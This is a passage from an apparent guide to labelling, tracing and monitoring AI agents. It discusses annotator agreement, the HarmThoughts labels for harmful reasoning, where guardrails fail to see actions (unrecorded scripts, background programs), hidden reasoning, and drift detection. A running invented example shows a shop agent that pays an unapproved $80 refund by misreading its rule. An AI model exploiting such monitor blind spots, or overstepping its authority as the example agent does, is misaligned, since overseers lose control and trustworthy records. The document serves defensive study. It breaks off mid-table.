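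κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The value is low because at least one person called 15 of the runs unsafe, and they agreed on only five of those.

A raw agreement percentage can be misleading. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports that labellers agreed 98.6% of the time on whether an agent had misused a tool. If misuse was rare in those runs, the labellers would have agreed on most runs by chance.

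Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers. Each item's score is the share of pairs of labellers who agree. If three out of four people choose the same label, three of the six pairs agree, so the item scores 0.5. The average score over all items is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share, and the formula is otherwise the same.

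People seem to agree less about reasoning than about actions. Shang and colleagues asked labellers how far an agent's written thought recognised a risk, and separately whether its action was safe. All three labellers gave the same answer for 41 of 82 thoughts and for 70 of 84 actions. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.51 for thoughts and 0.76 for actions. Labellers chose from four levels for thoughts but only two labels for actions, which probably explains some of the gap.

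*ATBench* (2026) reports a similar result. Three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs. Their labels matched the benchmark's in 82% to 86% of runs for where the risk came from, but in only 60% to 72% for how the agent had failed.

Judging whether an agent stayed within its authority over a whole run is also hard. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of labellers decided whether an agent had respected its stated authority and safety boundaries, and they agreed on 128 of 160 runs.

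### Why labellers disagree

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement, each with its own remedy. One is that raters may misunderstand the task, like those who judged the user instead of the chatbot, and need clearer instructions or more training. Another is that the guide may not cover a point and has to be rewritten. For example, some raters marked a reply as unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject when it could have refused or corrected the user, and the guide didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough.

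People may also disagree about what is harmful. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters as a group called this unsafe, apparently because they took it as medical advice, while raters with a high school education or less called it safe. Training raters more won't settle such a disagreement, and a majority vote hides it. Most of the demographic groups in the study considered some conversations unsafe that were labeled safe by majority vote.

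These causes overlap, since filling a gap in a guide often means choosing between values. At the shop, one labeller might pass run A because $80 seems a fair apology for a late parcel. The shop's owner, not the labellers, should decide whether that reason counts.

### The HarmThoughts labels

To build *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar and colleagues started from 4,358 traces that four open models had generated for *ReasoningShield* (2025), an earlier project on detecting unsafe reasoning. Each trace was already labeled safe, partly harmful or harmful. They removed the safe ones and sampled 1,018 of the rest, for a total of 56,931 sentences.

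Each sentence gets exactly one of 16 labels for its role in the trace:

| Group | What the sentence does, by label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Overrides an urge to refuse; recasts the request as acceptable; adds a warning but helps anyway | 2.9% |
| Enabling compliance | Assumes a harmless motive to justify helping; adopts a persona free of the usual limits | 2.1% |
| Executing harm | Breaks the harmful task into parts; supplies harmful knowledge; checks it for accuracy; works around an obstacle | 60.5% |
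| Concealing harm | Suggests ways to avoid detection | 3.5% |
| Safety-preserving | Notes a risk; proposes a safer alternative; cites a law or rule | 8.5% |
| Neutral | Considers what the user wants; weighs the ethics without deciding; adds nothing | 22.6% |

Many of these labels sound alike, so the guide gives tests for telling them apart. A sentence that only mentions a risk is a risk acknowledgement, but one that then turns towards helping, often with "but" or "however", overrides a refusal. A sentence is filler if a reader could delete it without losing anything.

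Twelve people took a screening test on sample sentences, and the eight who scored above 60% became the annotators. They worked in two groups of four, one labeling 359 sentences and the other 332. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. If the labels were about as common in these samples as in the full dataset, any two annotators agreed on roughly 79% of sentences in the first group and 84% in the second.

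That agreement is high for 16 labels, but new labellers working on new traces might well agree less. Kakkar and colleagues developed the labels by studying 691 sentences from 13 traces, and the two groups' samples add up to the same totals, so the annotators were probably labelling the same sentences the labels were designed to fit. The screening test also favoured people who read the definitions the way the designers did.

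The annotators and researchers then discussed the disagreements, refined the definitions and settled the final labels by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset using the definitions, with 13 human-labelled traces as examples, which cost $22.38.

To check the result, Kakkar and colleagues compared how often each label appeared in the human and machine sets, and the proportions were very close. But this doesn't show that the model labelled individual sentences correctly, because swapping the labels of any two sentences would leave the proportions unchanged. Having people relabel a sample is more informative. Wu and colleagues did this with 1,000 items from *TRACE*, and kappa between the human labels and the benchmark's was 0.84.

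Labeling by sentence was also sometimes awkward. In one of the example traces, a single "sentence" spends several hundred words describing how fake identity documents are made, used and detected, and all of it has one label.

### How well monitors reproduced the labels

Kakkar and colleagues tested LLM judges, models trained on their data, and methods that read a model's internal values, including probes. They scored each with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

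| Method | Macro-F1 on 16 labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on *HarmThoughts* | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given examples | 0.56 |
| Linear probes on four models | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, given examples | 0.41 |

They also merged the labels step by step, first into the six groups in the earlier table, then into harmful, safety-preserving and neutral, and finally into harmful and safe. With two labels, linear probes scored above 0.85, and two other methods that read internal values scored between 0.70 and 0.80. With all 16 labels, these methods scored between 0.25 and 0.50.

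The scores fall partly because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two labels but less than 0.1 with 16. The probes also had more information than their scores suggest, since the correct label was among a linear probe's five best guesses for about 97% of sentences. Still, a monitor that scores well on "harmful or safe" may fail to tell a real warning from an empty one.

All of these scores measure agreement with labels written by Claude, so if Claude made consistent mistakes, a model trained on its labels would score higher for repeating them. Judges can also fail to return a usable label, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did for 34% of sentences when given examples. Kakkar and colleagues say such failures often happened because a judge refused to process harmful text, which would be a serious fault in a guardrail.

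The dataset is of little use for measuring false alarms on ordinary work, because every trace in it came from a run already judged harmful or partly harmful. Nearly a third of its sentences are neutral or safety-preserving, but they appear among harmful ones. The shop needs to know how a monitor handles thousands of routine traces about late parcels. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of safe sentences, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 39% of safe 50-sentence traces.

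### Labels that depend on what comes next

In *HarmThoughts*, the label for "This activity is illegal" depends on whether the model then refuses or helps. Claude could tell which label was right because it had the full trace. Even a monitor with excellent judgment can't yet tell if it reads the trace as the model writes it, because the deciding sentence comes later.

The monitor could wait for a few more sentences. Waiting is safe if nobody else can read the trace and the model hasn't yet made its next tool call, but not if users see the reasoning as it appears. Early signs are also unreliable. In 70% of the traces that reached the "executing harm" group, the five sentences before the first sentence in that group contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse for complying.

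For each unsafe run, *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks the first step at which the risk is visible from what has happened so far, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which somebody could still prevent the harm. The labeller works in hindsight, knowing how the run ended, but the first mark reflects what a live monitor could have seen, so letting earlier steps through doesn't count as a failure.

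*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) avoids hindsight by labelling each proposed action using only the history before it. The labels are execute, ask and refuse, and "ask" covers acceptable actions whose purpose or target isn't clear yet. In run B, "ask" would be the right label at the moment of doubt, and "safe" would be the right final label. If a dataset had only the final label, asking would count as a mistake.

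### Why agreement doesn't show that the definition is right

Kappa measures whether people apply a guide in the same way, not whether the guide picks out the right things. If the shop's guide wrongly limited the approval rule to disputed orders, the labellers could agree perfectly that run A was safe.

Annotators can apply a label consistently, and a monitor built on it can still flag public health advice. In one human-labelled trace in *HarmThoughts*, the prompt asks what would happen if the user could infect someone with a sexually transmitted disease without their knowledge. The model remarks that chlamydia often has no symptoms, especially in women. The final label puts this sentence under harmful knowledge, although a health leaflet would include the same fact.

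Annotators can also reach higher agreement on the same material. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), people labeled patterns of reasoning in traces with a kappa of 0.29, which rose to 0.48 under a revised scheme. In *ReasoningShield*, three experts discussed their differences on a practice set until their kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.80.

Revision and discussion are worthwhile, because labels that nobody can reproduce are useless. But they can also lead annotators to adopt a convention just because it is convenient. Under the guide for *HarmThoughts*, opening sentences such as "Okay, so I need to figure out..." almost always count as considering what the user wants. This rule prevents disagreement, but the label may not be accurate for every such sentence.

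A builder needs evidence beyond the labellers' judgments to check the definition itself. The shop could show a sample of labelled runs to the people who bear the losses and ask which ones they would have wanted stopped. It could also look for refunds it later regretted among the runs labelled safe.

### A labelling guide for run A

The guide below applies the task definition to refunds, and only to the question of authority.

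| Part | Text of the guide |
|---|---|
| Question | Has the agent paid, or settled on paying, a refund that needs staff approval and doesn't have it? |
| Unit | One reasoning passage, one tool call or one reply. A reasoning passage runs until the next tool call or reply. |
| Context | The system prompt, the customer's messages, the retrieved texts, the approval records and everything the agent has done so far. Don't look at later units until you have labelled this one. |
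| Unsafe | Refunds on one order would total more than $50, staff have not approved this, and the agent requests the payment or decides to. |
| Cannot tell | The approval records are missing, or the passage breaks off before the agent decides. Note which. |
| Safe | Everything else, including a passage that considers such a refund and rejects it. |
| Precedence | The system prompt outranks the agent's interpretation of it. If a passage contains both a doubt and a decision, label the decision. |
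| Disagreement | Two people label separately. A third decides where they differ. Keep all the labels. |

These examples go with it:

| Example | Label |
|---|---|
| The agent asks a member of staff to approve $80 and waits. | Safe |
| "There's no dispute, so I can refund $80 without approval." | Unsafe |
| "Is the rule only for disputed orders? It makes no exception, so I can't refund this." | Safe |
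| The agent pays a second $40 refund on the same order without approval. | Unsafe |
| The agent pays $80 and says that a manager agreed, but the approval records are missing. | Cannot tell |

In run A, the order lookup is safe, but the reasoning passage and the refund call are unsafe. The reply is safe because it only reports a payment the agent has already made. The labellers then reread the whole run and label it unsafe. They mark the reasoning passage as the first visible sign of trouble and the refund call as the last chance to prevent the loss.

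A labeller who thinks the customer deserved the $80 must still mark the refund as unsafe. If the shop's manager agrees with the labeller, the shop should change the $50 rule and then relabel the runs.

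## Recording prompts, reasoning and tool calls

Labellers can apply the refund guide only if, during the run, the application saved everything the guide requires them to read. A live monitor needs most of the same material before the $80 leaves the shop's account.

### Run identifiers and spans

When a customer's request arrives, tracing software gives the run an identifier, usually a long random number. Every program that handles the request copies this identifier into its records. The agent, the order database and the payment service may keep their records in different places, but one search for the identifier finds all the records from that run.

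Each record, called a span, covers one operation, such as a model call, a document search or a tool call. It has a name, a start time, an end time and a result, as well as the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. In run A, one span covers the whole run, and the model calls and tool calls are its children. If the refund tool had called a currency converter, the converter's span would have been a child of the refund's.

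Span parents and times show the order of events, but a reviewer also wants to know which text an output drew on. Some of these links are easy to save. When a model requests a tool, the request includes a call identifier. The tool's span can include the same identifier, so the reviewer can match a payment to the model output that requested it. The span for a search can list the documents it returned. The shop should also save each document's version, because somebody may edit the help page after the run.

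### The record of run A

In this invented record, run A has the identifier R-2071. It used version 14 of the system prompt and version 3 of the guardrail's written rules, which contained no rule on refunds.

| Span | Parent | Seconds | Operation | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0–9.2 | Whole run | "Why is my order late?" | The final reply |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1–1.8 | Model call | System prompt, question | Request to look up the order (call c1) |
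| 3 | 1 | 1.9–2.2 | Tool: order lookup (c1) | Order number | Carrier delay, no dispute, no approval on file |
| 4 | 1 | 2.3–6.0 | Model call | All of the above | Reasoning: the approval rule is for disputed orders. Request to refund $80 (call c2) |
| 5 | 1 | 6.1–6.8 | Tool: refund (c2) | Order number, $80 | Paid |
| 6 | 1 | 6.9–9.1 | Model call | All of the above | Reply reporting the refund |

A reviewer can start from the payment and work backwards. Span 5 shows an $80 payment, and its call identifier, c2, leads to span 4. The input to span 4 included an order record with no approval and the $50 rule, which makes no exception for undisputed orders. The model had the information it needed, so the error occurred in span 4. The reviewer can tell from the rule version why no guardrail stopped the call.

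The same refund could have come about in other ways. Version 14 of the prompt might have left out the $50 rule by mistake, or the lookup in span 3 might have returned another customer's approval. The reply would look the same in every case. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs these fields:

| Field | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Prompt version and text | Whether the model had the $50 rule in its instructions |
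| Rule version and verdict | Whether a guardrail checked the refund, and against what limit |
| Name of the model that answered | Whether the provider used a different model from the one requested |
| Full input to span 4 | Whether the order record reached the model |
| Tool arguments and result | How much the agent asked for, and whether it went out |
| Approval status at the time of the call | Whether staff had approved the refund before the payment |

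The last field needs a timestamp. If a manager approves the $80 the next morning, a reviewer who looks only at the current approval records will think the agent followed the rule.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Programs from different companies can share such records only if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes shared names called semantic conventions. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for model calls, document retrievals and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating and calling agents.

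These conventions aren't finished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the project moved all of them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that the group in charge could work at its own pace. The new repository had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). In October the conventions were still marked "Development", which means names and structures may change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, still calls them a reasonable bet because it considers the main concepts settled.

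Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, warns that a dashboard may silently lose part of its data when an update renames a field. A monitor that reads the refund amount from a named field could fail in the same way, so the shop should test after every update that the monitor still receives the amount.

Supporting each new agent framework also takes a lot of engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes trials in which agents write the recording code. A program called Weaver checks the resulting records against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code.

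The default settings matter more to a reviewer than the names. Under the conventions, recording software should leave out prompts and outputs unless the developer asks for them, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional. With the defaults, the record of run A would show that the agent called the refund tool at 6.1 seconds, but not the $80 or the reasoning that led to it.

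A developer can opt in to storing the text on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best suited to testing and other settings where privacy rules allow it. For live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. The conventions from before the June move have no field on model calls for the version of a prompt or guardrail rule, so the shop would have to add its own.

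### What happened and what caused it

The record shows that the carrier delay was in the model's input before the model requested the refund, but not that the delay caused the refund. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supported the outcome, each of which requires a different method.

Ordinary logging shows what happened, because the software records each input and output. Finding out what influenced an output requires rerunning the step with something changed. Suppose the shop reruns span 4 twenty times with the original input and twenty times with the delay removed. If the agent requests the refund 15 times in the first set and twice in the second, the delay probably contributed to the request. One rerun of each version would show little, because the model's answers vary. The reruns also need the exact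 original input, the same model and settings, and a dummy refund tool that pays out no money.

A reader has to judge evidential support, in this case by comparing the agent's claim about disputed orders with the $50 rule, which contradicts it. Influence and support can each occur without the other. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause a payment without justifying it, while a staff approval can justify a payment that the agent would have made anyway.

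The survey classifies links by how they were obtained. The recording software produces "instrumented" links, a person or model infers others afterwards, and the agent "declares" the rest itself. The sentence about disputed orders in span 4 is a declared reason. Declared links are the weakest of the three, because a model can cite a text it didn't use or act on one it never mentions.

Finer logging therefore helps less than a builder might expect. The survey recommends step-level logging and spending the rest of the budget on rerun facilities and human annotation, since a token-by-token log shows neither influence nor support. The survey argues this from definitions and doesn't test it in a working system. But the advice seems right for run A, where the reviewer could find the faulty step from six spans.

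The survey also distinguishes ordinary logs from tamper-evident ones, which show if someone has changed them. It found no reports of this protection among the recording systems it reviewed. In Run E, the manager who ordered the false denial about the heater could delete that order if he were able to edit the record. The shop could send a copy of each span to storage that neither the manager nor the agent can change.

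### Which actions get checked

Span 5 exists because the refund went through a tool whose calls the shop had arranged to record. If the agent had paid through a script instead, the refund might have left no span. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to find such gaps by comparing a guardrail's own records with those of an independent observer.

It first analyses the guardrail's source code and predicts which of the 15 action paths the guardrail can check. It then sends a fixed set of 15 actions through a working installation, including tool calls, file writes, program launches and direct network connections. A script replays the actions without a language model, so every trial is the same. A sensor in the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and the network, records what happens. Before each trial, the guardrail must refuse one forbidden action to show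 that it is running. Otherwise, actions could appear to have bypassed a guardrail that hadn't started yet.

Each action then gets one of three main results: "checked" if the guardrail evaluated it, "bypassed" if it took effect without evaluation, and "prevented" if something outside the guardrail's policy, such as a network block, stopped it.

Toyoda and colleagues also worked out what a guardrail could check from each of eight positions. The table gives four of them and leaves out paths where the result depends on the installation:

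| Position of the guardrail | Paths it can check, of 15 | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool calls | 1 | The full content of those calls |
| Gateway for all tool servers, remote and local | 3 | The full content of those calls |
| Inside the software that runs the agent's tools | 5 | Tool names, arguments and the session |
| Operating system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

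A guardrail in the kernel covers the most paths but gets the least useful information. It could detect a connection to the payment service, but not that the connection was for an $80 refund on a particular order. Five of the 15 paths are visible only from the kernel, including background programs that keep running after the tool call that started them has ended.

The trials broadly matched these predictions, but they covered only four of the 15 paths. A gateway combined with a check inside the agent's software evaluated all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a guardrail in the kernel, evaluated seven of those eight, allowing six and stopping one, but missed all seven tool calls because it had no checks attached to them. Together, they would have evaluated 14 of the 15 actions if each had worked as it did separately, but nobody tested this.

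"Checked" means only that the guardrail evaluated the action. Every refund would still count as checked if the rule's limit were mistakenly set to $5,000 instead of $50. The figures are still useful to a builder because they show where the guardrail doesn't evaluate actions, and better rules or a better judge can't help there.

A run record can include only what the recording software can observe from its position in the system. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes automatic records of model and tool calls that go through its gateway. Calls that bypass the gateway need another source. The shop could match the refunds in the payment service's ledger to the spans in its run records every night. Any refund without a span would have taken an unrecorded route.

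### Hidden reasoning and work handed to other agents

To record span 4 in full, the shop also needs access to the reasoning trace. In 2025, the main reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google returned summaries of their reasoning to developers, while open models such as DeepSeek-R1 returned the full text. A summary of span 4 might read "Reviewed the refund policy and decided to compensate the customer", which leaves out the mistaken exception. The reviewer would still know from the span's input and output that the fault arose there, but not how the agent justified departing from the rule. Even the full text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

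Providers have made other parts of a run easier to record. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta of OpenTelemetry trace export in October 2026. Developers can send traces from Anthropic's model interface, managed agents and software libraries to the monitoring tools they already use. These traces record the run, but they may not include the full reasoning.

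The shop's record should show when reasoning has been withheld or summarised. Otherwise, a blank field could mean that the model didn't reason, the provider hid the text or the recording software failed, and a labeller would have no good basis for choosing between "safe" and "cannot tell".

Delegation can create another gap when the second agent belongs to another company. A second agent run by the shop can copy the run identifier and add its spans to the same tree, but an outside agent may return only its final message. Suppose the shop's agent asks the carrier's agent to investigate the delay, and the carrier's agent replies that the customer is due $80. If the shop receives only that reply, a reviewer could see that the advice came from outside, but not what the carrier's agent had read. The shop can still record exactly what it sent and received, and apply its own approval rule to any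 payment that follows.

Toyoda and colleagues describe a similar condition for checks. A guardrail covers work delegated to a second agent if that agent sends its tool calls through the same software or inherits the same settings. They derived this from the designs and did not test it.

### Cost, privacy and access

Agents produce long records partly because each model call usually receives the whole conversation again. Suppose a run has 50 model calls, the first input is 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and each later input is 1,000 tokens longer than the one before. Storing every input in full takes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 1,275,000 tokens. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it from the spans takes 50,000 tokens plus the references, and a reviewer can still rebuild every input.

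Large deployments may produce too many records to keep and process in full. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that a bank could not practically keep and process every reasoning step and tool call from agents that take on new clients. They recommend closer monitoring where more is at stake, and point to network security, where companies may log one in every 1,000 data packets.

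Sampling at that rate is enough for traffic statistics, but it would probably miss rare bad payments. If 5 of the shop's 10,000 daily runs contained an unapproved refund, a random sample of one run in 1,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of including at least one of them. The shop would do better to keep every run that calls the refund tool and sample the ones that only answer questions. It has to decide at the end of each run, because it can't tell at the start whether the run will involve money.

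Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic reduced the extra computing for one of its output monitors from 23% to about 1%, by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged.

The records also contain personal data. The shop's include names, addresses and complaints, and run D includes a threat of violence. Reasoning traces can add the model's guesses about a customer, such as that she sounds ill or short of money. Staff who investigate slow replies need only times and error codes, so the shop can restrict access to the text to the few people who review flagged runs, and delete it sooner than the rest of the record. It can also replace names with codes before storage. It has to keep order numbers, amounts and approvals because reviewers need them to tell whether run A broke the rule.

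### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. An agent that only answers questions about parcels and pays small refunds is probably not high-risk.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, identifying substantial changes to the system, and monitoring it in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep any logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise.

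For most systems the Act doesn't list the fields to record, and it doesn't expressly mention reasoning traces. A company that logs every tool call but omits the reasoning could still argue that it complies. A log without the prompt version would be harder to defend if a reviewer needed that version to identify the risk.

The EU has postponed these duties through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

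## Detecting departures from expected outputs and actions

Once an application records its runs, a monitor can compare what the agent did with what the shop expected. The expectation can come from a written rule, the agent's past behaviour, or a model that predicts how runs will turn out. The choice matters because an action can meet one of these expectations and violate another. A $400 refund that a manager approved follows the shop's rules but is very different from most past refunds. An unapproved $80 refund breaks the rules even if the agent has paid one every day for a year.

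People often call any departure from expected behavior "drift" without saying what they are comparing the behavior to. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" for agents that refuse a malicious request in writing and then start carrying it out. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses the same term for steps that look safe one at a time but add up to a violation, such as reading a confidential file and later emailing a summary outside the company. In statistics, drift usually means a change over time, which may be harmless. An alert that reports only "drift" could mean any of these.

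### Output schemas

An output schema is the narrowest kind of written rule. It can require the amount in the shop's refund call to be a number and forbid extra fields. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature enforces such a schema, while an older setting guarantees only that the output is valid JSON, a common data format.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes constrained decoding as the dominant way to enforce a schema. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece from a list of candidates. Before each choice, constrained decoding removes the candidates that would break the schema. If the schema requires a number in the "amount" field, for example, the model can write a digit there but not a word.

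Enforcing the schema prevents a malformed amount, but the amount can still be wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured validity and correctness separately on a public test of tool calls. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not make more of them correct. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

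When models extract facts from documents, their output can fit the required schema and still contain many wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, and its output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only about 80% of its values and 47% of its full responses were correct. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American". The researchers' company included its own model in the comparison, and it came sixth.

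Enforcing a schema can also hide a sign that the model lacks information. A model that doesn't know the amount might leave the field out, and a check afterwards would catch the omission. If constrained decoding forces it to fill the field, the model may invent a figure. The shop can avoid this by allowing "unknown" as a value and pausing the run when it appears. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) adds that results depend on the combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and checking software, so the shop should test again after changing any of them.

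### Rules with a trigger, a condition and an enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed *AgentSpec*, a small language for rules about actions. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), one or more conditions that software evaluates as true or false, and an enforcement (what happens if all the conditions are true). In their example, when an agent is about to transfer money to someone who isn't a family member, the user has to confirm the transfer.

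A rule for the shop could look like this:

```
rule hold_large_refund
trigger refund
check
  order_refunds_exceed(50)
  no_staff_approval
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The developer writes each condition as a short function. The function for the $50 limit should count earlier refunds on the same order. The function for approval should check the shop's own records, because the agent may be mistaken about what staff have approved. In run A both conditions are true, so the refund waits for a person.

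AgentSpec can enforce a rule by asking a person, stopping the run, carrying out a preset action, or telling the model which rule it was about to break and having it plan again. It checks rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. Evaluating the rules' conditions takes a few milliseconds.

AgentSpec was tested on a simulated household robot given instructions that could cause fires, electric shocks or other damage. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules in force, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

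The results for an agent that writes code were more mixed. Across 750 risky prompts, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. They found that another 58 attempts went unflagged because the code didn't contain the flaw the prompt had asked for. The test favours the rules, since the researchers wrote them from descriptions of the same risks that the prompts tested.

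They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the household robot, its rules had about 96% precision and about 71% recall. One rule banned pouring liquids altogether, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. In the code tests, some rules protected only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples and missed similar ones. A person should therefore check a generated rule against both safe and unsafe cases before the shop relies on it.

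### A change across many runs

A written rule catches only what somebody thought to forbid. A comparison with past behaviour doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. Suppose that 4% of the shop's runs have included a refund over a long period, and that 70 of the latest 1,000 runs (7%) include one. If nothing had changed, the shop would expect 40. The count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.2, and z is the number of standard deviations between the actual count and the expected one:

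standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6.2

z = (70 − 40) / 6.2 ≈ 4.8

By chance, z would exceed 3 in only about one check in 740, and 4.8 far more rarely, so something has almost certainly changed.

However, the calculation shows only that there were 30 more refunds than expected. It doesn't show which of the 70 were wrong, or whether any were.

A shop's refund rate may rise even if its agent hasn't changed. Suppose the agent refunds one in five customers who ask about a late parcel and nobody else. If 20% of questions concern late parcels, 4% of runs include a refund. If a storm raises that share to 35%, the refund rate rises to 7%, though the agent treats each customer as before. The shop can check for this by comparing the refund rate for late-parcel questions before and after the storm.

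The agent can also get worse while the total number of refunds stays the same. It could keep paying 40 refunds per 1,000 runs but stop asking for approval. The shop has to count unapproved refunds separately to notice this.

The value of z can be misleadingly high. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but one storm delays many parcels at once, and one customer who finds a way to get refunds may tell others. The past rate may also be uncertain. If the 4% came from only 1,000 earlier runs, a test that accounts for that uncertainty gives a z of about 2.9.

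Repeated checking causes false alarms too. If the shop checks 20 measures every day and raises an alarm whenever z is above 3 or below -3, it makes 7,300 checks a year. Even if nothing ever changes, about 20 of them will raise an alarm.

### Distances between sets of outputs

The shop may want to compare all the outcomes of its runs together. In this invented example, the agent's behaviour changes in a different way in each of two weeks:

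| Outcome of the run | Last month | Week with more refunds | Week with more handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| Refund | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Handover to staff | 6% | 5% | 9% |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two columns. It is (2 + 3 + 1) / 2 = 3 percentage points for the week with more refunds and (3 + 0 + 3) / 2 = 3 percentage points for the week with more handovers. The distance is the same even though the agent paid out more money in one week and was more cautious in the other, so someone still has to check which outcome changed.

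Another common measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on ratios. If *p* is an outcome's past share and *q* its new share, the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of:

*q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

This gives about 0.010 for the week with more refunds and 0.007 for the week with more handovers. The refund week scores higher because refunds rose by a larger factor, and the formula doesn't measure harm. The divergence is infinite if a week includes an outcome that never occurred before, so a single use of a new tool can outweigh every other change unless the shop adjusts for it.

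For text, the shop can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of difference is cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| × |**v**|)

The cosine distance between the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. The shop could compare the average embedding of this week's replies with last month's, or measure the distance from one reply to the nearest past reply. Both comparisons use past replies as the reference rather than the user's request.

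Embedding distance is a poor guide to safety. "I have refunded $80" and "I have not refunded $80" can have similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words. A correct reply in Portuguese may be far from past replies in English. Averaging can also hide changes that cancel each other out.

### Rare, new and unsafe runs

Anomaly detection flags individual runs that differ from past ones. If the shop's past refunds averaged $20 with a standard deviation of $12, the unauthorised $80 refund in run A is 5 standard deviations above the average, and the approved $400 refund is almost 32 above it. A monitor that ranked refunds by how unusual their amounts are would place the approved refund well ahead of the unauthorised one.

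A run is rare if the agent has done something like it only a few times, and new if the agent has never done it. Whether it is unsafe depends on how the shop defines unsafe. The first run that uses a newly added gift card tool is new but may be safe. If the agent has misread the approval rule since launch, unapproved refunds are neither rare nor new, so the monitor will treat them as normal.

The shop should therefore have people review a sample of past runs before using them as a reference. It should also keep one reference fixed. If it recalculates the normal refund rate every week, a rise from 4% to 7% over a year adds only about 0.06 percentage points a week, and the monitor might never flag the increase.

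Anomaly scores work better for choosing which runs a person should review than for blocking actions. Blocking everything unusual would also block customers with unusual problems, who often need help most.

### Predicting where a run leads

A monitor can also use the state definition to estimate how likely a run is to end in a prohibited state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system of the same name, formerly called Pro2Guard, builds a Markov chain. A person who knows the application chooses a few yes-or-no conditions relevant to the danger. Each combination of answers is a state. Software then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities.

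One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. The conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. When the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen, the stove came on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.

A small chain for the shop's agent could have four states. In Reading, the agent looks up orders and rules. In Drafting, it writes a reply. A run ends when it reaches Finished or an unapproved refund. These are invented probabilities for the next step:

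| From | Reading | Drafting | Finished | Unapproved refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Drafting | 0.09 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

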